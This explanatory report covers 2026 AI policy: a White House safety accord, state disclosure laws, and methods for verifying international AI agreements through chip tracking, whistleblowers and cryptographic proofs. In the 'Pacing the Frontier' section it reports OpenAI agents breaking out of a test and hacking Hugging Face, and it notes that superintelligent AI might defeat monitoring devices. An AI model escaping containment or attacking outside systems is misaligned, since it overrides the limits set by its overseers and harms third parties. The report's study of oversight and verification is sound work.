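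4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the accord, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

It contained no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies say only that they "will aim" to convene the board committees by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task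 Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies will also produce plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for outside safety evaluations ten days before the signing, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*.

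### What the accord leaves undefined

The third layer depends heavily on the words "as intended". Suppose a company uses, as a control, an alarm that sounds when a model tries to connect to an outside computer. An auditor can confirm that the alarm works. But if engineers use untested models and the company never intended to stop them, no control has failed and the auditor has nothing to report.

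The accord also doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor may see, or which standard to apply. A few weeks of document review, at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, might satisfy it just as a year of inspection would. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the provision for outside assessments a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap is easy to see in the accord's text.

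The companies expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but the findings go to the board, and no layer sends them to the public or the government. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal notes that the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor are also undefined.

The accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump did speak of appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force that now exists, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has at least obtained dates, so a company that has hired no auditor by January will find this hard to hide. Outsiders will find it much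 harder to tell whether an auditor has done a thorough job.

### Calls for stronger powers

Some signatories want more than the accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Public opinion seems closer to Amodei's view. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

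Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under government supervision. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

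Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay calls for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed in September. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

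SB 53 can penalize a company for breaking its own commitments, but under Amodei's plan the government could stop a company that had kept every commitment and disclosed everything. The waiting period would also apply to work inside the company, which the transparency reports don't cover.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can pay for a compliance department and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a new competitor can. Officials would also need advice on which training runs are risky, and many of the people qualified to give it work or have worked for the leading companies, so a power to block training could become a way to block rivals.

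Whether this happens would depend on the law's details. If it covered only companies above a high revenue threshold, as most of SB 53's duties do, it would burden Anthropic and spare most newcomers. Amodei's motives matter less than these details, since a rule that suits Anthropic could still be a good one. The objection also applies to the accord that Sacks praised, under which the six companies together write safety standards for their own industry without needing a regulator's approval.

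### The case against binding rules

Binding rules can become outdated, which is a better argument against them than the one about motives. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report on AI. A statute based on that report would presumably have become outdated too, and a legislature can't replace a statute as easily as a company can revise a policy. Singer and colleagues favour collecting evidence first because they share this concern.

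In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. SB 53 still uses a threshold based on computing power, set at 10^26 operations, though it provides for yearly reviews. A developer that trains an equally capable model with fewer operations could avoid the law entirely.

Different state laws also create more work for developers. A developer may have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours to report the same one in New York, under slightly different definitions. Wiley notes that this conflicts with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a single federal one. Most companies could meet the strictest deadline everywhere, so the extra work is probably manageable with three states, but it would be much less so with thirty.

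The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, the vice president said on the day of the signing (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation can be quick. The accord required a one-page text and a lunch, and the first deadlines followed about nine weeks later, whereas Illinois's audit requirement will begin 18 months after enactment. Companies may also speak more freely to officials who can't fine them.

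Trump argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. If that were decisive, it would also count against the accord's external auditors.

None of this does much to stop a company from breaking its word when competition is fierce. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only regulation, robust legal liability and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Disclosure laws are a compromise. They make it illegal for companies to lie about their methods but leave them free to choose those methods, which answers much of the objection that rules go out of date.

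### The example claim under these rules

Suppose a large developer has stated, "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests," but its programmers have spent a month using model C, which is untested and above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

If the company made the claim in its published framework, it has broken California law, and the same conduct would break the New York and Illinois laws once they are in force. If the claim appeared only in a blog post, California could treat it as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, though the company might reply that the managers who wrote the post sincerely and reasonably believed it. If the company had never made the claim, none of the three state laws would clearly have required it to test model C before its staff used it. SB 53 requires only that the framework describe how the company reviews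 its risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and the company might argue that a month's use by a few programmers is not extensive.

No rule would require the company to tell the public about model C. California would receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the model internally, but there was none. Using an untested model does not count as a critical safety incident unless something goes badly wrong.

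Of the three states, only Illinois will require an independent audit. Its auditors should look for cases like model C if the claim is in the company's framework. Auditors under the White House accord might also look for such cases if the company counts testing before use as one of its controls, but they would report a breach to the board, which could keep it private. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models largely exclude models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, so the Commission's large fines might not apply.

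Amodei's plan would deal with the case more directly. If model C were much stronger than its predecessors, the plan would bar the programmers from using it to help build the next model until the waiting period was over, regardless of what the company had promised. Evaluators inside the company would have a fair chance of noticing if the programmers used it anyway. Under current laws, officials would most likely hear about model C from an employee, and SB 53 may not specifically protect the programmers who use the model every day.

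## Checking agreements between rival states

A law that slowed down American AI developers would not bind Chinese ones. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic telling the World Economic Forum that the industry could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. Each side would need a way to check whether the other was complying, and a small group of researchers is working on how the United States and China, or other rivals, could do this.

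### Why the checker assumes a hostile state

In this work, the party being checked is a government or a company backed by one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that it may spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Baker and colleagues add that a government could order its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI companies to cheat together. An auditor can usually compare a company's records with a supplier's, but that helps little if the supplier is taking part in the deception. Scher and Thiergart therefore want checks that make cheating vastly harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They think weaker checks are still worth having, especially in combination.

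Without good checks, rival states may not reach an agreement. They face the same pressure as companies that skip safety tests because they can't see whether their competitors are waiting. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. They point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

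States sometimes make promises that nobody can check, particularly when they give up little by doing so. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. They would give up far more by promising to stop training larger models, and it is harder to imagine either leader making that promise on trust.

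An agreement might also be unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, if it kept a long lead through export controls on chips and very good security for its models.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the people building the tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

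The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI development, but it does not ask for a slowdown now. As The Decoder summarises it, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't yet exist. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

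In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but only if both sides choose to use it.

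Very few people are building the tools that the letter asks for. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on them full-time, and that total spending on technical research aimed at international agreements has been less than £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that does this work and would benefit from more funding, but other figures also suggest a small field. Baker and colleagues found that the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices, and that Longview Philanthropy expected to give $2–10 million for related hardware. Their research centre at RAND, an American think tank, also receives philanthropic gifts. Governments have begun to contribute. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), Amodo describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where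 a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including the bad ones.

### Three reports and their verdicts

Most of this work builds on three reports from 2024 and 2025. Their conclusions differ partly because they cover different rules.

| Report | Rules considered | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | States disclose where their AI chips are; known chips do no training run above an agreed size; results of model tests are genuine | Strong political will on all sides; states lead or back the main AI projects; cheats have billions to spend | Many agreements are probably checkable even at short notice if states admit inspectors, but most of the technical methods need years of work |
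| Harack and colleagues | Five families: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI | Developers can train models across many small data centres; algorithms improve fast; armies and spies use AI for secret work; treaties cover even that work | States could verify pooled projects today, and rules on data centres after about five years of serious effort; rules on AI weapons would remain hard |
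| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on the models, data and code in large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips working for months | The state is determined to hide violations, and its suppliers may help | Six layers of checks could eventually work; those that rely on people are nearly ready, but a state could probably evade the technical ones today |

The reports broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share authors. Miles Brundage worked on both of the 2025 reports, and Aaron Scher contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues.

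All three concentrate on chips because AI chips are specialised and only a few factories can make them, whereas an algorithm or a set of model weights fits on a small drive and electricity has countless other uses. The reports differ more over timing. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to three years for fitting existing chips with a secure processor and a tamper-proof case, and two to five years for replacing them with more secure chips. The estimate of several months assumes a focused effort, but the field has about 15 engineers and nobody is making such an effort yet.

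### Four ways to cheat

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each state would confidentially declare where its large groups of AI chips are and what they are doing. A state that wanted to cheat would then have four options, and the verifier would have to rule out all of them:

1. It could misdescribe declared work, for example by calling a training run a weather simulation.
2. It could describe the work truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules, perhaps because a model lacks a required approval.
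3. It could run undeclared work on chips that the verifier knows about.
4. It could run the work on hidden chips.

If the verifier can rule out all four, no large violation is left. A state might still do half of a forbidden training run on known chips and half on hidden ones, so that neither half is large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

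A system like this is roughly as good as its weakest check. Suppose the verifier has a 95% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of cheating but only a 30% chance of finding hidden chips. A sensible cheater will hide chips, so the overall chance of detection is about 30%, and spending more on the other checks will barely change it.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each layer could in principle catch all four kinds of cheating, so if one layer failed, the others would still be in place. Three of them are technical and use a different tool for each kind:

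| Layer | Misdescribed or forbidden work | Undeclared work on known chips | Hidden chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran, and the verifier's tests run on them in secret | The signed records have to account for everything | Chips refuse to work without authorisation | Hackers have often broken such features, and states might have to replace millions of chips |
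| Taps on the network between chips | The data passing between chips has to match the declaration; separate trusted chips test the models | Data that no declared work explains | Sealed servers refuse to work without authorisation | The most thorough taps need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work and test the models | Chips use more power than the declared work needs | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrapyard | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |

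The technical layers depend partly on older methods. A lock that stops a chip from working without authorisation is useful only if the factory built it in, and somebody still has to find the millions of chips sold without one.

The other three layers rely on people, and each can reveal any kind of cheating. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for their government to silence them. In interviews, the verifier would ask staff a narrow list of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies in the answers. National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted messages and hacking, with or without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies.

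These methods work because large AI projects need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people who know about a secret project independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. The real chance is probably lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. It will also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

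Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on personnel alone. That seems right, but personnel also protect the technical layers. A government that wanted to sabotage the monitoring devices would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan.

### Finding 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and Thiergart give 40% as an example of average utilisation during training. At that rate, the hidden chips do 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, useful operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

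Doubling the number of chips halves the time. The time also falls as algorithms improve, because a developer needs fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to produce would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

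| Hidden chips | Days to do 10^26 operations | Days for an equally capable model, one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 960 | 320 |
| 5,000 | 580 | 190 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 96 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 | 3 |

After two years, 1,000 chips can do in less than a year what 10,000 could do in 290 days at the start. A treaty that banned only runs above 10^26 operations would allow this run, which would be far below the limit. The states would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for ever smaller groups of chips.

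Searching for suspicious buildings would probably not be enough. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. The state could split its 10,000 chips evenly between two ordinary-looking data centres and train one model across both. If this made the run 30% longer, it would take about 380 days, which a patient government might well accept.

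Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Suppose the verifier has a complete register of 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023 by one estimate, and 10,000 of them, or 0.25%, are missing from their registered locations. If inspectors ask to see 1,000 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%. This method needs only a small sample, but it requires a complete register, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use. Inspectors would also have to distinguish diverted chips from broken or carelessly mislaid ones.

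Baker and colleagues don't expect any such system to work indefinitely, because as chips and algorithms improve, a forbidden project will eventually become too small to find. They see verification's role as watching the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Restricting research itself

If better algorithms gradually make limits on chips ineffective, a lasting halt would have to restrict the research that produces those algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how states could check compliance with such restrictions. The paper starts from a draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues to stop states from developing superintelligence prematurely. It leaves open which research to ban.

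Research is harder to check than a large training run mainly because it can require very little computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers produced around half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight such chips at 40% utilisation could do 10^21 operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size.

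Two things help the verifier. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a secret project to advance the frontier has to run bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. Also, only a limited number of people can do such work, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts. Scher notes, though, that close surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and ethical objections than surveillance of a person.

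The paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight target secret projects and include whistleblowers, intelligence work, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI, which might have to accept resident inspectors, register research plans in advance and let an AI system review their code. Five concern the use of known chips, and the last three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including education for researchers and speeches by world leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

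One of the more promising ideas is to review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but the team would want to use it on a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could then investigate any algorithm with no known origin. The idea fails if the state also has enough hidden chips for the final run, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

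Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate may be reasonable for companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, but it is little help in predicting how much research a government would do if it had decided to cheat.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

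Almost everyone in this field draws on nuclear arms control, and some of the precedents are encouraging. Treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and intelligence services and forbade interference with them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They also ran a Joint Verification Experiment to test verification methods together, which Milton would like to see repeated for AI. The negotiators did not insist on certainty. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, told senators considering the INF Treaty that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's provisions would be adequate.

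Missiles are easier to check than computations. Finding a banned missile establishes a violation, but an inspector who finds 10,000 chips still has to work out whether they are translating documents or training a forbidden model. From a distance, the chips also look much like any other computers. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, while AI changes within months.

Harack and colleagues give two other examples, at opposite extremes. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because nobody could hide the building of a battleship. But states can develop and store cyberweapons in secret, and Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on making them are infeasible. The largest AI training runs are closer to battleships, since they need enormous data centres, while research on eight chips is closer to cyberweapons. The table of hidden chips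 suggests that developing a given level of AI ability becomes easier to hide within a few years.

Inspection rights can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

### Intrusion, espionage and power

A system able to find hidden chips would be intrusive. Baker and colleagues set a threshold of thousands of chips for theirs, partly to exempt universities, small companies and home computers. This is reasonable for now, but the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. Scher and Thiergart accept that states might eventually have to monitor small data centres or even gaming hardware. Restrictions on research would be even more intrusive, involving monitoring software on researchers' computers and possibly lie detectors. Scher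 warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detection for similar reasons.

Governments will probably worry more about espionage, because a device that reads the data passing between a rival's chips could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple device, publish its design, take random samples apart and keep it off the internet. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and guard. The prover would supply its secret data and the verifier its secret tests, and the centre would release little more than a verdict. Commercial chips already offer a weaker version of this protection, but Harack and colleagues think it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. States could also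 make inspections less alarming by building AI data centres away from military sites.

Verification could also entrench the power of whoever controls it. If chips stop working without the verifier's permission, the verifier could cripple a rival's economy by withholding it. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such step, or let the verifier see each authorisation without being able to block it. Scher and Thiergart favour keeping AI chips in as few countries as possible, because fewer governments would then have to agree. They argue that people elsewhere could still use the chips over the internet. But the host country would control the chips and could cut off access, so governments without their own would have good reason to resent the arrangement.

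Even a fair and discreet verification system might arrive too late. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) warns that there is much less room for restraint once developers have released a new ability or nuclear planners have adopted it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that any mechanism designed today would withstand superintelligent AI, which might find new ways to make chips or break the codes that protect the monitoring devices.

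Under one proposal, states would not have to wait for new verification technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, and if necessary read the code running on the chips. But this would be politically difficult, because governments would have to let foreigners into their most valuable data centres. A crisis might persuade both sides to accept that. Otherwise, they would probably want less intrusive tools first, which is a good reason to fund those tools now.

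### The example claim in a rival state's laboratory

Suppose a rival government declares, "Our national laboratory runs no model until it has passed our safety tests." The verifier would first object to the rival using its own tests. The two states would have to agree on what the tests measured and what counted as a pass, and the verifier would want to keep some of the questions secret.

Checking whether a declared model passes its tests is easier than checking that the list of declared models is complete. The tests could run in a neutral data centre, where neither side would see the other's secrets. To check the list, the verifier would have to show that known chips had done no undeclared training and that there were no hidden chips. If all the layers of verification worked, they should reveal an undeclared large model trained from scratch, but they might miss an old model that had been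 lightly adjusted.

The date of first use is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues designed their proposed scheme for thousands of chips running for months, but a few programmers trying out model C might need only a handful. The researchers think power sensors would probably miss such small-scale use, and that it might involve too few people for anyone to report it. Network taps or security features in the chips might do better.

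Compliance would be easier to verify if the laboratory instead promised to keep a new model's weights in the data centre where it trained the model until the model had passed its tests. The verifier would then watch one building and what the model did inside it, instead of reconstructing when each programmer first used the model. Scher and Thiergart recommend confining models this way, but warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

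None of this helps if the laboratory trained model C on hidden chips. The verifier would then depend on intelligence agencies or somebody inside the project. A safety researcher who reported a breach to the authorities in California would have some protection under state law. A scientist in a secret government laboratory, however, would be passing information to a foreign power, and might reasonably want asylum for the whole family, which Scher suggests offering.

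## Technical evidence of what a data centre has computed

Verification now relies on people such as inspectors and informants, who can make mistakes, lie or leak what they see. Some researchers want to reduce this reliance by using technical methods. A developer would prove facts about a computation, such as which model ran or how much computing a training run used, without revealing the model or its data. Rival states could use such proofs to support a treaty, and company audits at the highest assurance level, AAL-4, would require them.

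### Hashes and commitments

Most of these methods start with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

A developer can use a hash to commit to something without revealing it. Suppose a company gives an auditor the hash of a model's weights on 1 March. If the company lets the auditor test a set of weights in June, the auditor can hash them and check that they are the ones from March, so the company can't swap in a safer model undetected.

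A commitment proves that a file has not changed since the company hashed it, but not that the file was accurate. The hash of a short or predictable file can also reveal its contents, because the auditor can hash every likely candidate and see which one matches. Adding random characters to the file before hashing it prevents this.

### Training transcripts

A commitment to a finished model reveals nothing about how the developer trained it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for a verifier to find out afterwards:

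1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding and records the copy's hash.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from regular points in the run.
3. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random and read the hashes.
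4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to the weights the chip recorded.
5. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is very close to the later checkpoint.

The verifier can save compute by repeating only a few segments of a run. Repeating ten of 1,000 segments, for example, takes about 1% of the compute used for the original run.

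The idea of repeating segments of training comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing who had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over ownership. Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original checks. Shavit's problem is harder still, because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript, unlike a thief claiming somebody else's model, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a convincing fake.

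One defence is for the developer to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, because much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at a task during training. This is a serious gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed related checks under the name "proof-of-training-data". One relies on the fact that a model does unusually well, for a short time, on text it has just trained on. If a developer says it trained the model on a document between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show this effect. The checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, but undiscovered attacks may still work. Shavit suggests that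 verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, since a developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will examine it.

The number of inspections looks manageable for very large runs. Suppose an agreement limits training to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the threshold in California's SB 53. For a developer with 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run twice the permitted size. If the run could be on any of 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000.

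A lower limit requires many more inspections. To police a limit of 10^25 operations across 10 million faster chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These figures assume that the chips have the recording software and that the verifier has a complete register of their owners. The same chips also run climate models and other work unrelated to AI, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI work. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt.

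### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment could let a developer prove what a chip is running now, without waiting for an inspector. When a program starts, the processor hashes its code and encrypts the memory it uses, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor then produces an attestation, which is a statement containing the hash, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published program.

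*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to safety tests. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the audit program into a sealed environment. The environment runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public register. Customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions stay private. A prototype ran typical audit tests on Meta's Llama 3.1.

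Attestation could also protect customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for encrypting users' data so that only servers shown to be trustworthy can read it, though Anthropic called the 2025 design "just a sketch". According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a security chip in this design measures every stage of a server's start-up, and another machine releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct.

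The main problem is that the company under inspection usually owns the chips. Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. noze notes that Nvidia's own description of its H100 security features excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Inspectors could look for damage afterwards, since most such attacks leave traces.

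In ordinary commercial audits, the evidence is often much simpler. According to noze, the evidence companies can show an auditor today is the log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log calls to a model unless the customer turns logging on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof confirms a statement about private data without revealing the data. The checker relies on mathematics, so they don't have to trust the chip manufacturer to be honest.

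Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Doing the multiplication in the usual way takes about 10^12 small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes about 3 × 10^8. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ with a probability of at least one half. After 20 tries with new random columns, the chance of missing a wrong *C* is less than one in a million, and the checker has done less than 1% of the original work.

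Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this idea to cover every step of a model's calculation. They also hide the private numbers behind random ones. They calculate the "random" challenges from a hash of the developer's commitments, so anyone can check the proof later without questioning the developer.

Proving what a model computed now takes much less computation than it used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype by researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. A provider commits to a model once and can then prove that the model produced a particular reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens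 (words or parts of words) a second, and that an ordinary processor can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds.

FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving which AI model produced a reply, proves 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Proving a reply still takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, so a company probably couldn't afford to prove every reply. But if it committed to all its replies and an auditor chose one in a thousand for proof, the proofs would add less than 10% to the computing used for the replies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical for the largest models, and that judgement now looks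 too pessimistic for spot checks of a model's replies.

According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which presents a competing system, FlashProve still leaves three gaps. It proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked next token differs from the ordinary version's in 7% to 9% of cases. By default a proof covers only one token, and it does not cover the random selection normally used to generate text. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

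Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices. Solberg tested it on open models with about 30 billion weights. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The proof matches the service only if the provider serves customers the whole-number version. For one test model, this version was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

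*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a provider runs its model as usual, records what the model does, and later proves a random sample of the calculations, within a margin for rounding. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip almost half of the promised computing and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10% makes a proof take more than six times as much work. The full proof system has so far run on models much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

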